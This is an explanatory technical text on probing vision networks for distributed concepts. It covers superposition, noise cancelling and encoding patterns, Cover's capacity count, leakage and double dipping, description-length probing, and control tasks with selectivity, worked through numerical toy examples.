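Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" for a representation that holds more features than it has dimensions, which here means more features than filters. They trained a small network to compress a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and then rebuild x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three if the features were usually active. If they were rarely active, it represented more than two features by letting their directions overlap.

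Overlap between feature directions causes interference. Suppose five features point in directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart. When only one feature is active, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions, and −0.81 along the other two. A threshold of 0.5 recovers the right feature. When two features that are not neighbours are active together, each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. The threshold then misses both active features and wrongly detects the absent one. If each feature is active in one picture out of a hundred, independently of the others, any given pair is active together in only one picture out of 10,000, and the network may tolerate such errors.

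A single filter detects features poorly in this arrangement. If one feature lies along the axis of filter 1, filter 2 responds with 0.95 to the next feature around the circle and with 0.59 to the one after that. A threshold on filter 2 low enough to detect the weaker feature also detects the stronger one. A probe along the weaker feature's own direction separates the two, as long as they don't occur together.

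Researchers use the word "superposition" in different ways. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses it when one neuron encodes several concepts, and uses "distributed representation" when several neurons encode one concept. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, similarly describe superposition as single units responding to mixtures of unrelated patterns. The filter that responds to dogs and stripes is an example of superposition in this sense, but not by Elhage's definition, because the layer has two features and two filters. A filter with mixed responses is therefore weak evidence that a layer holds more features than it has filters.

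Elhage and colleagues proved the effect only in small models and say it is very unclear how much of it carries over to real networks. For vision models, the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) list the assumptions behind it: there are many more directions than dimensions, the directions are nearly at right angles, and only a few are active at once. They argue that a decomposition can meet all three without matching any human concept.

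They tested this on three vision models, including DINOv2. A language model read captions of image patches, guessed what a unit responds to and used the guess to predict the unit's activations. The accuracy of those predictions did not correlate with the standard measures of autoencoder quality, which did not correlate with each other either. Chiaburu and colleagues also cite work on concepts that occupy several dimensions or that no linear probe can separate. Even the combination score may be too low for such concepts.

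### Noise cancelling

Suppose filter 1 responds to dogs and to grass, adding 1 for each, while filter 2 outputs 1 for grass and 0 otherwise. Half the pictures contain a dog and half contain grass, independently of each other. Filter 1 gives 0 for neither, 1 for a dog, 1 for grass and 2 for a dog on grass, so it can detect dogs with at most 75% accuracy. Filter 2 is no better than guessing. Subtracting filter 2 from filter 1 gives 1 when there is a dog and 0 when there isn't, so the combination detects dogs with 100% accuracy.

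The best probe therefore has weights of 1 and −1. Filter 2 responds the same way whether or not there is a dog, yet judging by the size of the weights, it matters as much for "dog" as filter 1.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe the same arrangement for brain recordings, with a heartbeat in place of the grass, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They worried that a surgeon might use a classifier's weights to decide where to cut.

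A negative weight is not a reliable sign of noise cancelling. In another of their examples, two classes have different means on channel 1 but the same mean on channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best weights are both positive and in the ratio 1 to 2, so the channel with no class information gets twice the weight. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.04 for channel 2 alone and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

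#### From probe weights to an encoding pattern

Haufe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A probe is a backward model, which calculates the concept from the activations. A forward model describes how the activations depend on the concept:

x = a·s + ε

Here x is the list of filter responses, s is the strength of the concept, ε is noise that is uncorrelated with s, and a is the encoding pattern, which Haufe calls the "activation pattern". Each entry of a gives the change in one filter's response when s increases by one unit.

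For a set of linear probes with weights W, Haufe and colleagues prove that there is exactly one matching forward model, with the patterns

A = Σₓ W Σŝ⁻¹

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the filter responses and Σŝ is the covariance matrix of the probes' outputs. For a single probe with weights w, whose output is the weighted sum ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the formula becomes

aₖ = Cov(xₖ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

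In the grass example, ŝ = x₁ − x₂ = dog. Since "dog" is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its variance is ¼. Its covariance is also ¼ with filter 1 (dog + grass) and 0 with filter 2 (grass). Dividing these covariances by the variance gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly places "dog" in filter 1 alone, whereas the weights are (1, −1).

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which they knew the true pattern. The weights of an ordinary linear classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising large weights raised this to between 0.65 and 0.76, depending on the penalty. The patterns calculated with the formula reached 0.96 or more.

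A probe's weights are proportional to a concept's activation pattern only if the filters are uncorrelated, and filters in one layer of a vision network rarely are. This makes it harder to accept Fong and Vedaldi's treatment of the learned weights as embeddings that show how a network encodes concepts. If two concepts have similar weights, their probes use filters in similar ways to correct for these correlations as well as to detect the concepts.

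Forcing most of a probe's weights to zero does not show how many filters carry a concept, because the probe can leave out filters that carry it. If two filters are identical copies, a probe that uses only one of them has weights (1, 0), but the pattern is (1, 1).

If the probe predicts the concept poorly, its pattern will include noise. The pattern will also have non-zero entries for filters that detect things often found with the concept. In a dataset where cows usually stand on grass, for example, the pattern for "cow" would include a grass filter.

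### Concepts that the probe assembles

Suppose one filter outputs 1 for fur and another outputs 1 for muzzles, and each outputs 0 otherwise. Among 200 pictures, 100 show dogs, 50 show fur coats and 50 show pigs, whose snouts activate the muzzle filter. The fur filter alone classifies the dogs and pigs correctly, and the muzzle filter alone classifies the dogs and coats correctly, so each scores 75%. A probe that adds the two outputs and predicts "dog" when the total exceeds 1.5 scores 100%.

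The weights are the same as for the two car filters, and only the bias differs. With a low threshold, the probe's output is positive if either filter is active, and a high threshold requires both. Fong and Vedaldi's segmentation probe has no bias, so with two filters it can detect either one but cannot require both. If fur alone and a muzzle alone must each give a total of zero or less, the two together cannot give a positive total. The probe would need a third filter to lower the total. Their classification probe has a bias, so it can require both without a third filter.

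There is a good argument that the network encodes "dog" in this example, because a filter in the next layer also computes a weighted sum with a bias and so could pick out dogs in a single step. Elhage and colleagues point out that linear operations make up most of a network's computation, which makes directions in activation space a natural format for it. Olah adds that many machine-learning researchers mean this kind of encoding when they speak of distributed representations. In his example of what he calls composition, a network with four colour neurons and four shape neurons can represent any of 16 coloured shapes by activating two neurons at once.

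The opposing argument is that the network detects fur and muzzles, and the probe combines them into the concept of a dog. A layer with 256 filters has 32,640 pairs of filters, and a linear probe can learn to require both filters in any one of those pairs. It seems wrong to conclude that the layer has 32,640 extra concepts. Composition may be a good description of how the network represents a particular dog, as fur, a muzzle and so on, even if nothing in the layer represents dogs as a category.

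The disagreement is about whether a concept counts as encoded when the next layer could easily compute it, or only when the network does compute it. Probe accuracy is evidence only about the first standard. Testing the second would require examining what the later layers do with the fur and muzzle filters.

### Which of these cases are distributed

Under the weakest definition, a concept is distributed if a linear probe needs several filters to reach its best score. All six cases meet this definition, including noise cancelling. The score gap establishes a distributed encoding in this sense, but only because the definition requires little more than a gap.

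Stricter definitions ask what the filters respond to. *Making Sense of CNNs* takes Fong and Vedaldi to mean that a pattern over several neurons encodes each concept and that each neuron helps to encode several concepts. The toy cases compare as follows:

| Case | Several filters vary with the concept | The filters also respond to other things | More features than filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies | yes | no | no |
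| Subtypes | yes | no | no |
| Direction between axes | yes | yes | no |
| Superposition | yes | yes | yes |
| Noise cancelling | no, only one | yes | no |
| Assembled by the probe | yes | yes | no |

"Distributed" best describes concepts that lie between the axes, with or without superposition, because several filters carry the concept and none is dedicated to it. "Redundant" seems a better word for noisy copies, since each filter carries the whole concept. When filters detect subtypes, the concept is distributed across the category but local for each picture, because one filter is enough to recognise any particular car. In the noise-cancelling case, one filter carries the concept and the probe needs the other only to cancel noise. The assembled case meets the definition only if one accepts that the layer encodes "dog" at all.

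The scores do not distinguish these cases. In the examples with subtypes, rotated axes, noise cancelling and assembly, the best filter scores 75% and the combination scores 100%. Sixteen noisy copies that each score 75% alone would together score 99.7%. A highly distributed code can also have a low combination score. Olah describes a code that represents all 16 coloured shapes with four neurons, but a linear probe cannot recover most of the colours or shapes from it.

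Converting the weights into an encoding pattern identifies the noise-cancelling case, because one entry becomes zero. It doesn't distinguish the other cases. With two filters weighted ½ each, the pattern is (1, 1) for noisy copies, for subtypes, for a "dog" direction between the two filter axes, and for fur plus muzzle. To tell these apart, we have to look at which pictures activate each filter. For example, two noisy copies respond to the same cars, while two subtype filters respond to different cars.

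## How much a flexible probe can score by itself

Inferring a distributed encoding from a score gap assumes that the probe itself does not add to the score. How safe this assumption is depends on probe capacity, the range of labellings a probe can fit regardless of what the activations represent. A labelling assigns "yes" or "no" to every image in a set. Twenty images have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible labellings, only one of which is correct for "dog". A probe that can fit most of the others would score well on its training images even if the activations had nothing to do with dogs.

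### What a probe can express and what it can memorise

A probe's expressive range is the set of rules it could compute from the activations given unlimited training data. A linear probe can express "fur and a muzzle" or "fur or a muzzle". However many images it is trained on, it cannot express "exactly one of the two", because no weighted sum is above a threshold for fur alone and for a muzzle alone but below it for both and for neither.

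A linear probe with 256 weights can memorise random labels for a hundred images, but not for ten thousand. More training images therefore make it harder for the probe to memorise labels, and they also make it easier for it to learn any rule it can express.

If activations lose no information about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) explain in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, a study of language models. For example, a deep network trained on the pixels of photographs can recognise dogs, but few people would say that the pixels encode "dog" in the sense that matters here. Probing researchers often describe this worry as the probe "learning the task". *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) uses this description and adds that larger probes also need more training data.

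Researchers can limit a probe by shrinking the set of rules it can express or by steering its training towards simple rules. *Pareto Probing* (2020) did both with probes for sentence structure. Limiting the number of independent directions a probe could read reduced its capacity. Penalising complicated weights made some solutions less likely, but the probe could still represent all of them. Researchers can limit probes on filters in the same two ways, by capping the number of non-zero weights or by penalising large ones.

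### Counting the labellings a linear probe can fit

If 20 images are ordered by a single filter's response, a threshold can go in 21 places. The probe can label either the images above the threshold or those below it "yes", which gives 42 combinations. All-yes and all-no each occur twice, so there are 40 different labellings. For N images, a filter with a threshold and either sign can produce 2N of the 2^N possible labellings. With 20 images, that is about one in 26,000.

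The general count usually goes by the name of Thomas Cover, who published it in 1965, although Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits several earlier authors, going back to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. Suppose a linear probe has D adjustable numbers, counting the bias, and N images are in general position, which means that the activations (with a constant 1 added for the bias) of any D or fewer images are linearly independent. The number of labellings the probe can fit is

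C(N, D) = 2 × [B(N−1, 0) + B(N−1, 1) + … + B(N−1, D−1)]

where B(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n, which is zero if i is larger than n.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one image at a time. Take any labelling that the probe can fit. If it can still do so with its boundary running exactly through the new image, a tiny shift puts that image on either side, and the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the boundary through a particular point uses up one adjustable number, so the labellings that double number C(N, D−1). This gives

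C(N+1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D−1)

and repeating the step from a single image leads to the formula. For one filter and a bias, D is 2, and each new image adds two labellings, which agrees with the count of 2N.

The number of labellings rises quickly as filters are added. For 20 images:

| Filters in the probe (plus a bias) | Labellings it can fit | Share of all 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.004% |
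| 2 | 382 | 0.04% |
| 4 | 10,072 | 1% |
| 9 | 524,288 | 50% |
| 19 | 1,048,576 | 100% |

A probe on all 256 conv5 filters has 257 adjustable numbers, so it can fit every labelling of up to 257 images and exactly half of the labellings of 514. The share it can fit falls steeply around 514 images, from 99.9% at 450 to about 0.02% at 600. Cover summarises this as a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight.

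An average scene class in Broden has 38 images. If a researcher adds 38 images without the scene, the 256-filter probe can fit every possible labelling of the 76, so a perfect training score would give no information about the network. It also would not determine how the probe classifies new images. The probe can fit every labelling of 77 images too, so some weights that fit the first 76 perfectly classify the next image as containing the scene, and others do not.

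Cover calls such an image ambiguous and shows that ambiguous images remain common until there are many training images per weight. For large probes and random labels that happen to be separable, his formula implies that about a third of new images are still ambiguous with four training images per weight.

These numbers overstate what happens with real data. Activations are not always in general position, and a filter that never fires or exactly copies another adds no labellings. More importantly, the count treats all labellings as equally likely, which 37steps' *curse of dimensionality* criticises as unrealistic for real recognition problems. Images of dogs tend to have similar activations, so a sensible training method will often find a boundary that also works for new dogs. Cover's count ignores this clustering, as well as the tendency of training methods to put the boundary midway between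 the classes. It therefore doesn't predict how much a particular probe will gain from its extra weights, though it does show that a good fit can mean very little.

### Why a larger probe never fits its own training images worse

Since the 256-filter probe includes every single-filter probe as a special case, its lowest possible training loss L can never be higher than a single filter's:

min L over all 256 weights ≤ min L over one weight.

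A penalty on the size of the weights doesn't change this, provided that both probes use the same penalty, because a weight of zero adds nothing to it. In practice, training may stop before it reaches the minimum, which is why a larger probe can have a higher training loss than a smaller one.

The guarantee applies to the loss that training minimises, but the reported score is usually something else. Suppose a small probe assigns the correct answers for four images probabilities of 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10. It gets three of the four right, with an average cross-entropy loss of 1.08. A larger probe that assigns them 0.90, 0.90, 0.45 and 0.45 has a lower loss of 0.45 but gets only two right. Accuracy or IoU can therefore fall even when the loss improves, though a larger probe usually improves those scores on its training images too.

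### How held-out images penalise memorising

Suppose one filter out of 256 responds to dogs, and its average response is two standard deviations higher when a dog is present. The other 255 filters produce only random noise. All responses are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent. The dog filter alone is right 84% of the time with a threshold halfway between its two averages.

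A simple linear probe gives each filter a weight equal to the difference between its average response to training images with dogs and to those without. For a useless filter, the true difference is zero, but the measured difference never is, so the probe adds a little noise from each of the 255 filters. We can calculate its approximate accuracy:

| Training images with dogs (and as many without) | Combination, on its training images | Combination, on new images | Dog filter alone, on new images |
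|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | over 99% | 64% | 84% |
| 40 | 98% | 69% | 84% |
| 80 | 95% | 73% | 84% |
| 160 | 91% | 77% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 83% | 84% |

The combination always scores higher than the dog filter on its training images and lower on new images. The gap on new images is largest where the training score is highest. With more data, the combination's score on new images approaches 84% but doesn't exceed it, because the other filters add no information that helps predict the label. So when a combination reliably scores higher than a single filter on properly held-out images, some of the additional filters must add such information.

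Held-out data can expose a lot of memorising. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports on 1,272 small neural network probes trained on the activations of language models. For 591 of them, the correct answer was almost always among the probe's top ten guesses on the training data. Only 165 of these generalised to test data; the other 426 scored below 10% on it. The paper describes this as the kind of failure that control tasks, which use random labels, are meant to detect, but the test scores alone revealed it.

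AlexNet may provide another example. Fong and Vedaldi found that classification probes scored lower on its fully connected layers fc6 and fc7, which have 4,096 units each, than on conv5. They suggest that the larger number of units makes the probes harder to train, but they also point to differences in how the layers represent concepts and in how the activations were pooled.

Testing on held-out images does much less to control for the range of rules a probe can express. A probe that detects dogs by combining fur and muzzle features keeps its advantage however many new images it is tested on, and the same is probably true of combinations of conv1 filters in AlexNet.

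### When memorising still raises a held-out score

Memorising training images raises a probe's score on test images only when the test images share something with the training images that new examples of the concept would not, or when the test scores influenced the choice of probe.

If a test image is a near-duplicate of a training image, such as a slightly cropped copy, the probe can reuse the answer it memorised for the training image. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for such pairs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small photographs. In CIFAR-10, 3.3% of the test images had duplicates, and in CIFAR-100, 10% did, nearly all of them in the training set. One network misclassified 26.1% of the CIFAR-100 test set but 2.9% of the test images with duplicates in the training set.

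When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates in the test sets with new images, the error rates of six networks rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the networks hardly changed. But all six could memorise the whole training set, so the duplicates had helped them about equally. A single filter with a threshold can memorise almost nothing, so duplicates would mostly help the combination. If 10% of a test set is duplicates, a probe that gets all of them right and 75% of the other images right scores 77.5%.

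The effect is not always large. Removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely changed the results of *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which trained image models on up to 300 million pictures.

A probe can score well by recognising which source an image came from. Suppose 90% of the images labelled "striped" come from a collection of close-up photographs, but only 10% of the other images do. A probe that recognised close-ups and ignored stripes would have a balanced accuracy of 90%. Splitting the images at random into training and test sets doesn't help, because both sets contain the same mixture. A larger probe has more ways to recognise a source, such as by its typical colours, sharpness or framing. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes models that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's images but did not generalise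 to another's.

A probe can also memorise categories, and its answers then carry over to new images of the same categories. Suppose the images of each dog breed, car model and type of chair form a tight cluster of activations. The N in Cover's formula is then effectively the number of clusters, so adding images from the same clusters doesn't reduce the probe's capacity. With 100 clusters in general position, a probe on 256 filters could learn any division of them into "yes" and "no", even a random one, and would also label held-out images from those clusters correctly.

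Hewitt and Liang's random tasks for language probes give every word in the vocabulary a random label. A probe that memorizes these labels can predict them in new text because most words recur. Its highest possible score is roughly the share of words in the test text that also appeared in the training text, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Similarly, an image probe for "dog" may have learned only a list of breeds. Testing it on breeds absent from training would show whether it had learned anything more general.

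If a researcher tries several values for the number of filters, the penalty or the length of training and keeps the one with the best test score, that score is biased upward because the choice was fitted to the test set. For example, if 20 probes each have a true accuracy of 80%, their scores on 100 test images have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of the 20 will score about 87% if their errors are independent. Probes trained on the same images make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller. It still favors filter combinations, because a single filter usually has no such settings to tune. Hewitt and Liang used the same held-out sentences to decide when to stop training and to evaluate their probes. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated some of those experiments and reported scores on a separate test set.

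Kapoor and Narayanan show how badly such mistakes can distort a comparison of a complex model with a simple one. They collected reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together identified errors in 329 papers, and found leakage between training and test data in every field. They also re-examined studies that predicted civil wars. When they corrected the leakage in the studies that claimed an advantage for complex models over logistic regression (the same kind of model as a linear probe), the advantage disappeared.

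### Choosing the best of 256 filters also uses capacity

A single-filter probe has only one weight and a threshold, but the researcher has usually chosen its filter from 256 candidates. Each candidate can fit 40 labellings of 20 images, two of which (all "yes" and all "no") are the same for every filter. By choosing among the candidates, the researcher can therefore fit up to 256 × 38 + 2 = 9,730 labellings. That is nearly as many as a probe on four fixed filters can fit, so in this case the choice of filter adds about as much flexibility as three more weights.

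Suppose a researcher has 40 images, half of them with dogs, and 256 filters that have nothing to do with dogs. If each filter classifies the images at random, its number of correct answers has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 3.16. The best of the 256 will get about 29 right on average, or 72%. If the researcher may also choose each filter's threshold and sign to fit the images, the best filter's average accuracy rises to about 77%. With 400 images and fixed thresholds, it would be about 57%.

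Using the same data to select something and then to test it is an error that *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls circular analysis, or "double dipping". On the images used for the selection, the single filter's score is too high, which by itself makes the score gap look too small. The combination's score is also too high on those images, usually by more.

Scoring the chosen filter on held-out images removes the inflation but doesn't correct a bad choice. Suppose one filter has a true accuracy of 70% and the other 255 are useless. With 40 images, the good filter gets 28 right on average, while the luckiest useless filter gets about 29. The researcher will pick a useless filter more often than not, and it will score about 50% on new images. The measured gap between the single filter and the combination is then too large, because the single-filter score is lower than the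 accuracy of the best filter in the layer.

The conv1 filters that Fong and Vedaldi chose for cats, chairs, dogs, horses, cows and trains had validation accuracies between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. These classes are common, so a shortage of images is a less convincing explanation than it is for rare concepts, and conv1 may have no good filters for them. Either way, when a single filter scores below 0.5, part of the gap between it and a filter combination is due to chance.

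### Charging for capacity with description length

Voita and Titov propose to penalize a probe's capacity instead of limiting it in advance. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe helps, because she can use a short code for labels that the probe predicts with confidence. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so she has to send that too. The minimum description length (MDL) is the length of the shortest message that describes both the probe and the labels.

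If the probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A probe that can't distinguish "yes" from "no" gives each a probability of ½, so every label takes one bit. If a probe gives its answer a probability of 0.84, the label takes about 0.25 bits when the answer is right and 2.6 when it is wrong.

Voita and Titov estimate the description length in two ways. The variational code adds the number of bits needed to send the probe's weights to the number needed to send the labels. Weights that can vary widely without harming the predictions take fewer bits, because Alice can send them with less precision. The online code, also called the prequential code, avoids sending the weights.

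1. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, the random starting point and the training method. They divide the images into blocks, with small ones first and larger ones later.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses that probe to encode the labels of the next block.
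5. They retrain on all the labels Bob now has, and repeat until Alice has sent everything.

With blocks that end at images t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels of images tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁)

where pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first tᵢ images. Voita and Titov's first block holds 0.1% of the data, and the blocks then grow until the last covers half of it. A probe that needs many examples pays for its early mistakes, so a short code requires both accuracy and fast learning.

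This example uses the same layer, with one dog filter and 255 useless ones. There are 640 images, half with dogs, and Alice encodes each label with a probability equal to the probe's accuracy at that stage.

| Images in the block | Probe trained on | One filter, accuracy | One filter, bits | 256 filters, accuracy | 256 filters, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | nothing | – | 40.0 | – | 40.0 |
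| 41–80 | 40 images | 84% | 25.2 | 64% | 37.7 |
| 81–160 | 80 images | 84% | 50.5 | 69% | 71.8 |
| 161–320 | 160 images | 84% | 101.0 | 73% | 134.2 |
| 321–640 | 320 images | 84% | 202.0 | 77% | 248.1 |
| **Total** | | | **419** | | **532** |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 640 bits. The single filter reduces this to 419 bits, and the combination reduces it only to 532. Choosing the filter adds few bits, because naming one of 256 takes 8 bits and the dog filter stands out clearly after the first 40 images.

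The combination does better if 16 of the 256 filters respond to dogs, even if each filter's average responses to images with and without dogs are only one standard deviation apart. The best single filter is then right 69% of the time and needs about 575 bits. The combination is right on 89% of new images after 40 training images and needs about 201 bits. It still uses extra bits because of the weights on useless filters, but the additional useful filters save more bits than that.

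Voita and Titov's experiments compare tasks and networks using a fixed type of probe. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict parts of speech, such as "noun" or "verb", and to predict random labels attached to each word. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe's accuracy was 96.3% for the random labels and 93.7% for parts of speech. The online code was much longer for the random labels, at 302 kilobits against 173 for parts of speech, because the probe needed far more examples to learn them. The variational code pruned unneeded neurons from the probes, and the probes for random labels kept several times as many neurons in their hidden layers.

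Accuracy also changed with the probe's settings. On the lowest layer, accuracy ranked the real and random tasks wrongly in 8 of 10 settings, while code length ranked them correctly in all 10. A network with random weights was similarly hard to tell from the trained one by accuracy (95.7% for random weights and 97.8% for trained, in ELMo's first layer above the word vectors), but its code was about 50% longer.

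The two codes agreed for language models, but this may not hold for images. Voita and Titov mention earlier work on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which the variational code compressed much less than the online code. The online code is also easier to use, since it only requires training an ordinary probe several times. Researchers still use description-length probing, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

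Code lengths from datasets of different sizes are not comparable. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) points out that if the activations don't fully determine the labels, every new label adds to the code length, which grows without limit. The paper proposes surplus description length, which subtracts the bits that a predictor with a fixed quality from the start would need for the same labels. In the first dog example, the best possible predictor needs about 0.63 bits per image, or 404 bits for 640 images. The surplus is then about 15 bits for the single filter and 128 for the combination.

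The lowest possible loss on real data is unknown, so *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses the trained probe's test loss instead. This makes the measure computable for a dataset of any size, but a probe that performs poorly after training can then have a small excess, so comparing two probes also requires their test scores.

Description length mainly penalises memorising, and the penalty per image shrinks as the dataset grows. By a standard approximation, each fitted weight adds ½ log₂ n bits to the code for n images. With 100,000 images, 255 additional weights add about 2,100 bits, or 0.02 bits per image. Any combination that shortens the encoding of the labels by more than this has a shorter total code than a single filter, even if its advantage comes from assembling "dog" from fur and muzzles or from detecting the grass under a cow.

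## Control tasks and probe selectivity

Description length is greater for a probe that needs more examples before it predicts well. A control task measures memorisation more directly, by giving the probe labels that it can learn only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 for probes on language models.

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the activations for one word in a sentence and assigns the word one of 45 tags, such as "plural noun". For the control task, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "dog" got "adverb", then "adverb" was the right answer for "dog" in every sentence of the training and test text.

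The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can predict them only by identifying the word from the activations and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, so a selective probe does well on the real tags and badly on the random ones.

### Results from language models

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first layer of ELMo above the word vectors. These are some of the results, in percent:

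| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same, with dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, reading only 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer is far better at memorising random tags. Hewitt and Liang therefore suggest that its extra 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags may come from the probe rather than from ELMo. The linear probe still gets 71.2% of the random tags right, so using a linear probe doesn't rule out memorising.

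They also tested several ways of restraining a probe. At some settings, shrinking the hidden layer, limiting the number of directions a linear probe can read, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) each raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Training on fewer sentences helped for part-of-speech tagging, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn the real rule than to memorize random tags. Dropout, which switches off random inputs or units during training, was the most popular restraint at the time, but it did not reliably make probes with hidden layers more selective. Stopping training early made little difference for tagging.

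Selectivity can be negative. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: attach to yourself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe scored only 89.0% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might still prefer the more complex probe, because the simpler one may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

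The two tagging probes also made different errors. The probe with a hidden layer often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural names. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected "ends like a plural" and "is a name" separately and combined them. The vision probe that detects dogs combines fur and muzzles in a similar way, but the tagging probe's combination gave the wrong label.

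### Random labels for single images

The simplest way to adapt control tasks to vision is to give every image a random "yes" or "no", train the probe on some of the images and test it on the rest. Because images do not recur as words do, the probe cannot learn the labels of held-out images from training, so any probe scores about 50% on them, whether it has one weight or a million.

Suppose a single filter scores 75% on "dog", a combination of 256 filters scores 90%, and both score 50% on random labels for held-out images. Their selectivities are 25 and 40 points. The gap is still 15 points because the control subtracts the same number from both scores.

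Recent studies of vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, have used controls of this kind. *To See or To Please* (2026) trained probes to distinguish a model's activations with the picture present from its activations without it, and the probes were at least 99% accurate. As a control, it trained the same kind of probe on 1,000 sets of activations with the picture present, after labeling a random half of them 1. These probes scored at chance in every layer of all three models. When *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) shuffled its image labels, probes on a model's visual activations scored 10.4% on common objects and 4.7% on dog breeds. It takes these low scores as support for its probing method.

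A probe of any capacity would be expected to score this low. The control can still reveal mistakes in an experiment. For example, if a researcher chose the filter or the training settings using the test images, a control that repeats the whole procedure will score above chance. A probe's score on its own training images with random labels does depend on its capacity, but it is only a measured version of Cover's count.

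The random labels should also have the same frequencies as the real ones. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) used 191 questions about pictures with four possible answers, A to D, and drew the control answers with equal probability, but A was correct 71 times and D only 23 times. A probe that ignored the activations and always answered A would score 37% on the real task and about 25% on the control, for a selectivity of 12 points. This imbalance doesn't change the study's conclusions, because it reports selectivities above 25 points where it concludes that the model encodes the answer and below 10 where it concludes that the model doesn't. Hewitt and Liang avoided the problem by drawing random tags at the same frequencies as the real ones.

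*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists control-task scores first among its standards for probing studies. It describes a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". This description doesn't require anything to recur, so a vision researcher who followed it literally would run the weak version of the control.

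### A control task with recurring classes

A useful control task for vision needs something that recurs across images as words recur across sentences. Object classes and scene categories are the obvious candidates.

1. Choose a concept that covers many classes, such as "animal".
2. Give each class a random "yes" or "no", with the same share of "yes" as the real concept has. All images of a class get the same label, in the training set and in the held-out set.
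3. Repeat the whole comparison with these labels. Choose the best single filter again and train the combination again, on the same images and with the same settings.
4. Score both probes on held-out images of the same classes.
5. Repeat with new random labels and average the results, because one draw may happen to be easy. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small models trained on logical tasks, used ten random shuffles.

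Suppose that half of 1,000 classes are animals, that the best single filter recognises animals with 70% accuracy, and that a combination of all 256 filters reaches 95%. We can estimate the control scores if we assume that all images of a class produce nearly the same activations and that the filters' responses to the classes are independent.

For one filter, the control measures how well a threshold on its response separates classes with random labels. The best of 256 filters classifies about 56% of the classes correctly. For the combination, a least-squares fit with D parameters on N classes has an expected accuracy of roughly Φ(√(D/(N − D))), where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian probability. With D = 257 and N = 1,000, this is Φ(0.59), or 72%. Held-out images of the same classes give the same results because the images of a class are similar.

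| | Best single filter | 256 filters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" | 70% | 95% | 25 points |
| Random labels for the classes | 56% | 72% | 16 points |
| Selectivity | 14 points | 23 points | 9 points |

The gap in selectivity is the combination's selectivity minus the single filter's. It is also equal to the score gap on the real concept minus the score gap on the control:

gap in selectivity = (95 − 72) − (70 − 56) = (95 − 70) − (72 − 56) = 9 points.

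The combination gains 25 points over the single filter on animals, but it also gains 16 points on an arbitrary list of classes. The remaining 9 points are better evidence that the activations group animals together.

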